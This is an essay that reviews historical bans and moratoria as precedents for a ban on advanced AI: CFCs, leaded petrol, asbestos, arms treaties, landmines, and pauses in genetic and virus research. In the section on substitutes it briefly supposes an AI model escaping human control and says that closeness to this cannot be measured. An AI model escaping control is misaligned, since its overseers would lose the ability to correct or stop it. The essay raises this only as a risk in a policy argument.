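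A legal exemption may do more lasting damage. The treaty does not restrict ozone-destroying chemicals that factories turn into other products, because negotiators expected only 0.5% to escape and the quantities to decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would have been at the expected leak rate and the 2000 level of use. At current rates, they would delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

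Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and don't deplete ozone but do trap a lot of heat. In 2016 governments agreed to the Kigali Amendment, under which richer countries will cut HFCs by 85% by 2036 and most others by 80% by 2045. It should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Switching to HFCs was still better for the climate than keeping CFCs, because over a century a kilogram of the most common HFC warms the planet about an eighth as much as a kilogram of the CFC it replaced.

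### The moratorium on leaded petrol

In 1921, before he worked on CFCs, Midgley discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stops engine knock, which happens when the fuel ignites too early. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell it. In October 1924 five men at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after the compound made them delirious, and other workers died at plants in Ohio and New Jersey. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. In May 1925 Ethyl suspended sales while the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, set up an inquiry.

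His committee of scientists had about seven months. It examined 252 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers, and compared those who had handled leaded petrol with those who had not. In January 1926 it reported that it had found no good grounds for prohibition. It also warned that wider use over many years might cause illness that such a short study could not detect, and asked for further research at public expense. Sales resumed that year. Congress never paid for the research, and the lead and motor industries funded most of the research on the subject for the next four decades.

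The committee looked for signs of poisoning in grown men who had handled leaded petrol for two or three years at most, and it did not overlook obvious evidence. The harm to children's intelligence later mattered most, but Herbert Needleman did not publish his well-known study linking lead in children's baby teeth to lower test scores until 1979. Extending the moratorium by a few years might well have revealed nothing. The more serious mistake was to lift it on the understanding that research would continue, then leave most of that research to the companies that sold the product.

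Waiting would also have been fairly cheap. Midgley and his colleagues knew that alcohol prevented knocking too, although treating a gallon took far more alcohol than lead, and nobody could patent it. When American regulators finally required refiners to remove the lead, they mostly made up for it by processing the oil differently. In 1985 the EPA estimated that the benefits of removing nearly all the remaining lead would be more than ten times the cost.

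Leaded petrol was phased out partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which American car makers began fitting in 1975 to reduce smog. New cars therefore needed unleaded fuel regardless of lead's effects on children. Between 1976 and 1980 the average American's blood lead fell by 37%, closely following the decline in lead used in petrol. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it, in 2021, 95 years after the American moratorium ended. Towards the end of the phase-out, almost all of the lead additive came from one company, Innospec, which pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it.

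Michael McFarland and colleagues (2022) estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 points per person and nearly six for people born in the late 1960s. They had to infer exposure before 1976 from petrol sales. Their estimate also includes harm from lead in paint and pipes, which blood tests can't distinguish from lead in petrol, so some of the loss would have happened without leaded petrol. The link between lead and lower intelligence is still very well established, because studies in several countries have found it after allowing for family background.

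The number of deaths prevented is much less certain. The UN Environment Programme says that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. That figure comes from Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield (2011), who applied largely American results to the rest of the world. Lead raises blood pressure and damages arteries, but researchers disagree about how much. For 2019, the Global Burden of Disease study attributed about 900,000 deaths to lead from all sources, while Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana (2023) attributed 5.5 million. Even a tenth of the UN's figure would be 120,000 lives a year.

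The leaded petrol case is the best historical argument against ending a moratorium just because a quick study found no harm. But it is a single case, and people remember it because the lead turned out to be harmful. They would probably have forgotten the year's suspension if it had only inconvenienced motorists.

### Asbestos and the hundred-year delay

Asbestos resists fire, heat and corrosion, and builders used it in thousands of products. But its fibres scar the lungs and cause cancer, often decades after someone inhales them. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the sharp particles were injuring workers. In 1998 the British government decided to ban white asbestos, the last type in common use, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*.

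A century somewhat exaggerates the delay, because Deane's warning was isolated and strong medical evidence came only in the late 1920s. A British government study in 1930 found lung scarring in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined, and Britain responded with rules on factory dust. By 1934 Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, had written that people had "badly missed" chances to prevent the disease, in a passage quoted in Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*. A full ban still came more than 60 years after there was good evidence. *Global Asbestos Disaster* gives a high-end estimate of about 260,000 asbestos deaths a year worldwide.

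The EPA began work on a US ban on asbestos in 1979 and issued it ten years later. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives were discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That is about $2 million to $5 million per life, which is not excessive, but the cost per life varied widely between products. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three quarters of the expected deaths, while banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives for at least $128 million.

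Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the rule. The judges held that the law required the least burdensome measure that would work, and that the EPA had compared a total ban only with no further regulation. They also faulted the agency for refusing to study the substitutes, because a death caused by a substitute mattered as much as one caused by asbestos. An engineering report that the EPA had commissioned left open whether asbestos-free brake linings would be safe in cars designed for asbestos ones. The likeliest replacement for asbestos pipe was PVC, and the agency had estimated elsewhere that PVC plants might be causing as many as 20 cancer deaths a year.

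The judges were right about substitutes, and the same reasoning would have helped Germany before it closed its reactors. But another of their criticisms suggests that the ban was worth more than the EPA had claimed. They objected that the agency had counted only the lives saved in the first 13 years, although a 20-year-old starting work then would be at risk for decades longer. According to Rothschild (2024), the EPA banned no chemicals under the same law between the ruling and 2016, when Congress strengthened the law. *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (Bergeson & Campbell, 2025) explains that the new version dropped the "least burdensome" test.

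American companies mostly gave up asbestos without a ban. They used about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 and less than a tenth of that by 1989, after tighter limits on dust, tens of thousands of lawsuits by sick workers and the bankruptcy of the largest producer. By the time the EPA tried again to ban it, in *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024), consumption was below 0.1% of its peak. Only three companies still used raw asbestos, in eight plants that make chlorine and caustic soda.

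Converting those plants will cost about $3 billion, but the owners would have replaced the old equipment over the coming decades anyway. The EPA therefore estimated that the ban would have a net effect on them ranging from a saving of $1 million a year to a cost of $43 million a year, depending mostly on the discount rate. It valued preventing the cancers it could count at no more than $6,000 a year, because so few people were still exposed. The replacement equipment also uses less electricity, and the resulting reduction in air pollution may be worth much more. A ban in the 1950s would have been harder to carry out but would have saved far more lives.

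The Trump administration announced in June 2025 that it would reconsider the rule. It dropped the plan within weeks after an outcry, according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration pulls back on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban* (2025). Olin, one of the three remaining users, withdrew its lawsuit in May 2026 and asked for two more years to comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA’s Chrysotile Asbestos Rule* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed the other challenges because no challenger had shown that the rule harmed it or its members.

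The ban therefore stands, but the court did not decide whether it is lawful. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026) notes that another panel of the same court, which shared one judge with this panel, had recently struck down a similar rule on the solvent methylene chloride. The ban also does not cover the asbestos already in American homes and schools, according to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization's *Major Industry Petitioners Withdraw Key Scientific Challenge in Asbestos Litigation* (2026).

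### Why the substitute matters so much

People used CFCs to keep food cold, and once another gas could do that, a ban cost most of them very little. Where no substitute was ready, governments usually made an exception. The EPA's 1989 rule exempted asbestos in rocket engines, and small American aircraft went on burning leaded fuel long after cars had stopped. The United States let makers of albuterol inhalers, which relieve asthma attacks, use CFCs until the end of 2008. Even after that delay, the replacement inhalers were under patent, and Anupam Jena and colleagues (2015) found that the average insured patient's share of the price rose from about $14 to $25.

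A ban can also push companies to develop or find substitutes. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had looked for alternatives in the 1970s but largely stopped because nobody would pay more for them. In 1986 it said it could have replacements ready in about five years if regulation created a market. It then supported an international limit, and later made money selling HFCs as replacements. Electronics companies had thought CFCs were essential for cleaning circuit boards, but found that they could use water instead or change the solder so that the boards didn't need cleaning.

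Bans are easier when there are few producers, because officials can watch a handful of factories more easily than millions of customers, and one large company's change of mind can lead the rest of the industry to follow. But those producers need something else to sell. According to *Barriers and Facilitators to the Elimination of Asbestos Related Diseases*, four countries mined 99% of the world's asbestos, and together they were still producing more than two million tonnes a year. *Prevention of Asbestos Exposure in Latin America* cites a finding that bans would not reduce employment or GDP in producing countries, but a town that depends entirely on a mine could still suffer.

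The harm also has to leave a measurable trace. Scientists could find illegal CFC-11 in the air hundreds of kilometres from the factories, and doctors could test a child's blood for lead. Asbestos took longest partly because the cancers appeared decades after exposure, by which time many of the people who would die had already breathed in the fibres.

Opponents of an AI ban can reply that these were narrow products with benefits that people could get in other ways. That is mostly true in hindsight, but few people thought so at the time, when CFC makers were warning of enormous costs. Advanced AI resembles CFCs in having few producers, but nobody can measure how close a model is to escaping control the way a blood test measures lead or a chemist measures chlorine. Existing models and specialised systems, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, could supply some of the medicines and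 discoveries that people hope for. They would not fully replace a superintelligence, which appeals to people mainly because it could do what nothing else can.

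## Have countries kept their promises to give up weapons?

Arms treaties are a closer precedent for a ban on advanced AI than most environmental rules, because a country that gives up a weapon may be defenceless against one that secretly keeps it. Rivals would face the same problem under an AI ban, whereas a company that gives up CFCs can sell something else. Governments have kept some promises to give up weapons for decades and broken others from the start. Since 2025, five European states have left a treaty that many people regarded as a success.

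### The failed plan of 1946

At the start of 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some of its officials were considering giving them up. A group of advisers led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer thought inspections alone would never stop countries from making bombs. They proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of producing bomb material. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so no country would have a big head start in making bombs if the scheme collapsed.

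Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, made it tougher. He wanted swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto, and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The United States would give up its bombs later, so the Soviet Union would take the main risk first. Five days afterwards the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which the United States would take the main risk first. Countries would destroy all their bombs within three months, and each would punish violators under its own laws.

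In December ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the plan could not pass. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined" because the two governments already distrusted each other and were negotiating largely for propaganda. Better drafting would probably not have helped. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

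### The test ban

The first big nuclear treaty to succeed required much less. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections were needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. Detecting tests in the air didn't require inspectors, since other countries could collect the radioactive dust that drifted around the world.

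The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, all stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although some of their underground explosions leaked radioactive material. France and China refused to sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

Researchers disagree widely about how many people the fallout killed. The National Academies (2003) reviewed a US government study that estimated about 11,000 extra American deaths. The economist Meyers (2017) estimated 330,000 to 441,000 between 1951 and 1973, from the Nevada tests alone. The government study estimated people's radiation doses and applied known cancer risks. Meyers (2021), in *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy*, instead estimated how much fallout landed in each American county and looked for changes in death rates. This method can pick up deaths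 that the other one misses, but it may also count deaths caused by something else that was changing in the same counties.

One estimate of the lives saved by the treaty is hard to believe. Quartz's *US nuclear tests killed far more civilians than we knew* (2017) reports Meyers's estimate that the ban might have saved between 11.7 and 24 million Americans. The United States went on testing underground until 1992. Spread over those years, the lower figure would be about 400,000 deaths a year, a fifth of all deaths in the country. The government would surely have moved or stopped the tests before that many people died.

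Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities* gives a more plausible global estimate, that all atmospheric tests will eventually cause two million or more cancer deaths. Those tests had a combined yield of about 440 megatons, equal to the energy of 440 million tonnes of TNT. The three countries that signed the treaty had set off about 93% of that before they stopped, more than half of it in 1961 and 1962. If they had set off the same amount again, the estimate implies that about 1.9 million more people would have died of cancer.

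Like the high estimates for Chernobyl, this depends on how much harm very small doses of radiation do. Tilman Ruff, who co-wrote the report, says in AFP's *They poisoned us* that radiation is much more dangerous than people used to think. Even if the report overstates the danger tenfold, the ban could have prevented nearly 200,000 deaths.

The treaty also restricted peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, but the lost benefit was probably small. American engineers had hoped to blast out a harbour in Alaska and a new canal across Central America. The treaty banned any explosion that sent radioactive debris across a border, which made the canal plan very difficult. Underground explosions were still legal, but they disappointed their supporters. Three tests in New Mexico and Colorado released natural gas from rock, but the gas was radioactive and nobody wanted to buy it.

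The Soviet Union carried out more than 100 nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. One in 1965 created a lake in Kazakhstan and sent radioactive material as far as Japan. Another in 1966 sealed a gas well in Uzbekistan that had been burning for almost three years. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty helped end Project Orion, an American plan for a spaceship propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. The physicist Freeman Dyson had worked on Orion, but he spoke in favour of the treaty before the US Senate.

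The treaty did a lot for public health but very little to slow the arms race. The armed forces kept designing new warheads, and the United States and the Soviet Union carried out about three quarters of all their tests underground.

### Who gave up the bomb?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, treats countries unequally. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons, but had to pursue negotiations on disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any, and in return could get help with civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks on them by tracking their uranium and plutonium. Some supporters of an AI treaty hope that inspectors could count advanced chips in a similar way.

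In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. Only five had tested one by then. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* compares Kennedy's forecast with the total in 2023, which was nine. The forecast had already failed before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, though people often credit the treaty with the difference between the two numbers.

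Still, Matthijs Maas reports in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent Russia the warheads they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Libya, which had been violating the treaty, gave up its programme in 2003 and 2004.

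India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. Iraq joined, but ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. The inspectors learned how far the programme had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. They did better in North Korea, where they caught the government cheating in 1992 because plutonium samples did not match what it had told them. But no other government was willing to go to war to stop North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

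Some countries that gave up weapons were later attacked, which could discourage others from disarming. When Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear warheads in 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia has since invaded it twice. Muammar Gaddafi, who agreed in 2003 to give up Libya's nuclear weapons program, was overthrown and killed in 2011 after NATO joined a war against him.

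Nobody knows how many lives the Non-Proliferation Treaty has saved. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, but that would also be true if the treaty had made no difference and the world had been lucky.

### No limits since February 2026

The five recognised nuclear powers have not disarmed, though the two largest made deep cuts. The American and Soviet arsenals together peaked at more than 60,000 warheads in the 1980s, and the American and Russian arsenals now total about a sixth of that. In 1987 the two governments agreed to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 of them under inspection. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

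New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting the US and Russian nuclear arsenals. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) explains that each country could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, until the pandemic stopped the visits in 2020. The war in Ukraine kept them from resuming.

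New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to respect its main limits for another year, but Donald Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. China had roughly 410 warheads in 2023, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that their statement contained no steps towards limits on nuclear weapons. Trump told Reuters afterwards that it was "very hard" for a country with 4,000 nuclear weapons to give up half (*Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*, 2026).

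The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests that the United States, Russia and China could all promise to stay below New START's old limit of 700 missiles and bombers. China might agree because it is unlikely to exceed that number anyway, but for the same reason the promise would restrain it very little, at least for now.

### A convention without inspectors

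The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or storing biological weapons, though it leaves most research on dangerous germs to national rules. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help weaker countries. The convention has no inspection system. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

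The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. It soon set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business. Tens of thousands of people worked for it at dozens of sites, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Some Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

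In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. At least 66 died. The authorities blamed infected meat, which many Western scientists found plausible. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak, and an American and Russian team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson investigated. They asked survivors and relatives where each victim had been in the days before falling ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from a military laboratory. Farm animals had died further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. The team concluded that the laboratory had released a cloud of spores, perhaps weighing less than a gram.

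The Soviet government hid a huge violation for about two decades, even after an accident killed dozens of people in a large city. American intelligence suspected the truth early on but couldn't prove it. Inspectors might also have struggled to prove it, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of honest companies.

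The convention may still have done some good. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and no country is known to have used biological weapons on that scale since. But the convention may not be the reason, because the Soviet Union could have used its biological weapons in war throughout the Cold War, including before the convention, and did not.

### Chemical weapons

Countries agreed in 1925 not to use poison gas, but they could still make and store it. Germany and Britain both had large stocks in the Second World War and did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst whose work AI Safety Fundamentals reprints, attributes this to fear of retaliation. Japan used gas against China, which couldn't retaliate with gas. Scharre also thinks it helped that "no gas" is a simple rule. Germany and Britain also tried to avoid bombing each other's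 civilians, but that limit was less clear and soon broke down.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans possession. Members must declare their weapons and the factories that made them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the weapons being destroyed and visit ordinary chemical plants. Members can demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, although no member used this power in the treaty's first 25 years.

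Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, 11 years after its final deadline. The delay was mostly for a good reason, since burning or neutralising old nerve gas near American towns is dangerous.

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The American government put the toll at more than 1,400. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it did so within weeks because the United States was threatening to attack. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries destroyed.

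Syria kept some of the chemical weapons it had promised to give up. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people, and the government used chlorine in many other attacks. Investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations held the government responsible. Russia then used its Security Council veto to end their investigation, the kind of obstruction Baruch had wanted to prevent in 1946. The other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took away Syria's voting rights in 2021.

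Even so, a government that had held 1,300 tonnes of chemicals had far less to use in a long civil war. It killed far more people with bombs, shells and bullets than with gas, so some of the people the treaty saved from gas probably died in other ways.

### Landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids members to use, make, store or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when someone steps on them. Mines designed to destroy tanks are still legal. The treaty doesn't require routine inspections, but members report on their stocks each year. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined.

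Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). Landmine Monitor (2014) found that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured about 25 people a day in 1999 and nine a day in 2013. That is about 5,800 fewer casualties a year, even though record-keeping had improved. The treaty was not the only cause of the decline, because several wars had ended and donors were paying to clear minefields.

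Casualties have since risen, reaching 6,929 in 2025, or about 19 a day. Figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) show that half were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. They wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" to defend NATO's border with Russia and Belarus, according to the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*. Finland joined them, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland now plans to buy almost 15 million mines and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. Together,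 these would replace more than a quarter of the mines that treaty members have destroyed.

Ukraine can't leave in the same way, because a withdrawal doesn't take effect while the country is at war. Instead, it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the rules don't allow, and it has been making and laying mines.

The International Committee of the Red Cross questions whether antipersonnel mines are worth having. It points out that Iraq laid nearly nine million mines in 1991, and its enemies got through them in hours. But in 2023 dense Russian minefields did much to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive, and governments on Russia's border have paid more attention to that example.

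### Did the promises restrain anyone?

Some people conclude from this history that bans hold only when armies don't much want a weapon, or when nobody feels threatened. Nixon gave up biological weapons that his advisers considered nearly useless. The nuclear powers gave up atmospheric tests once they could test underground, and made their biggest cuts to their arsenals as the Cold War was ending. The Soviet Union wanted biological weapons and kept making them, and Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty when they felt threatened.

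Others think that norms and inspections have stopped countries from having weapons they did want. Saddam Hussein had used gas against Iran and Iraqi Kurds, and had tried to build a nuclear bomb. After 1991, UN inspectors found and destroyed most of what he had left. The United States invaded in 2003 to remove his remaining weapons, but found no stockpiles. South Korea and Taiwan, which both had dangerous neighbours, worked towards a nuclear bomb in the 1970s, then stopped under American pressure.

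The first view can become circular, because if a country gives up a weapon, people may conclude that it can't have wanted the weapon very much. Maas warns against this, and adds that people tend to forget weapons that nobody built. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to avoid the problem by estimating how inclined each country was to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They found that members were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons than similar countries outside it. This is decent evidence for the second view, although a statistical model can't fully account for a government's private intentions.

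The five countries that left the landmine treaty are still members of the chemical, biological and nuclear treaties, although they face the same threat whichever weapon they are considering. A serious threat is therefore not enough to make a country abandon every ban. Mines are cheap and would help slow an invasion, while gas would be less useful and would horrify their allies. The five countries also have less need for their own nuclear weapons because NATO's nuclear powers protect them. Military value seems to explain more of their choices than fear alone does, but alliances and reputation matter too.

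It is harder to judge whether inspections make countries keep their promises. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, whereas Russia destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which did. But the second convention came after the Cold War, when Russia was poorer and less hostile, and that may explain some of the difference. Inspectors also did not find everything, since Britain concluded that Russian agents had used the nerve agent Novichok in an attempted murder in Salisbury in 2018. Inspections do seem to make large violations harder to hide, as they did in North Korea, but other countries still have to respond.

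The United States was strong enough to pressure Iraq, South Korea and Taiwan into restraint. It used force against Iraq and threatened to withdraw its support from the other two. No country could put the same pressure on the United States or China.

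## What happened when scientists paused dangerous research?

Scientists have sometimes agreed to stop risky work without a treaty or inspectors forcing them to. Supporters of an AI moratorium often cite the pause in genetic engineering that American biologists called in 1974. It lasted only seven months, and the field still went on to produce important medicines. Pauses in other fields have gone less smoothly.

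### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, rang Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found an easy way to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Biologists call the joined DNA recombinant DNA, and many laboratories would soon be able to make it.

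In July 1974 Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses until scientists understood the dangers better or could contain them. They also proposed an international meeting early the next year. No law backed the request, but university laboratories seem to have complied. The Soviet biological weapons programme took up the same techniques in secret.

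About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Nearly all the scientists voted to resume the paused research, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. The rules set four levels of laboratory containment, from an ordinary bench to sealed cabinets behind airlocks. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, including a strain that needed nutrients not found outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained forbidden.

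Researchers then tested the danger by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed no special precautions. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, got bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and American regulators approved it in 1982. A hepatitis B vaccine made in yeast followed in 1986.

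James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon regretted it and thought the fears were imaginary. The feared epidemics of cancer or untreatable infection never came. The rules also hindered researchers. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory because it could not find a secure enough laboratory in the United States.

Diabetics could use insulin from pigs and cattle in the meantime, but children who needed growth hormone got it from the glands of corpses. More than 100 French patients, most of them treated between 1983 and 1985, later died of a brain disease they caught from the hormone. Synthetic growth hormone reached the market in 1985. If the restrictions delayed it by even a year, some of those patients might have lived without the delay, although clinical trials took much longer than the pause.

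Watson was right about the danger, but nobody could have known that in 1974, because the mouse experiments came several years later. Finding out how to proceed justified a seven-month delay. The episode is weaker evidence that pausing prevents disasters, since there was probably no disaster to prevent.

### Cloned and edited babies

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries banned the cloning of babies over the following years. The United States never passed a federal ban, although some states passed their own. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration, because governments disagreed about whether to allow cloned embryos for research.

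There is still no confirmed case of a cloned baby, but the bans are probably only part of the reason. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so cloning a person would have meant many miscarriages and probably some badly ill children. Few people wanted to use cloning to have a child, since infertile couples had other options.

In 2012, biologists showed how to use CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for editing genes. Three years later, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to make babies from gene-edited embryos until the method was safe and there was broad social consensus. They did not say who would decide when both conditions had been met.

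In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls had little to gain, because doctors can already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child, and the edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people. He had argued that his work met the criteria in a 2017 report by the American National Academies. Several American scientists had known of his plans and had not made them public.

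A court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. China then made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, though five of the 75 had exceptions. None of the 96 expressly allowed such pregnancies.

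In 2019 scientists including Berg and one of CRISPR's inventors, Emmanuelle Charpentier, proposed a moratorium of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. The same year, several American start-ups said they wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited disease, and one of them, Preventive, raised about $30 million.

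The pause on editing embryos has probably prevented little benefit so far. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing would mainly help the few who cannot produce a healthy embryo, unless it became safe enough to use for protecting children against common diseases.

### Making viruses more dangerous

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in wild birds, while critics feared an accident or a terrorist using the methods to make the virus. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause this work for 60 days, and they later extended the pause to a year.

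In October 2014 the U.S. Government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious through the air in mammals. Mishaps with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories a few months earlier had shaken confidence in the labs' safety, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Officials said in advance that the pause would end when they adopted a new policy.

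Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* reports that 21 studies lost funding. Gain-of-function research gives a germ abilities it did not have. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* exempted tests on naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to make the viruses more dangerous, and routine flu surveillance continued. The pause did not apply to privately funded work. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, later said that the agency had funded some gain-of-function experiments throughout the pause.

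The NIH allowed one grant to continue that paid for experiments on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to the NIH, those viruses were too distantly related to the Covid-19 virus to have evolved into it. People still disagree about how the pandemic began, but the grant turned many American politicians against the whole field.

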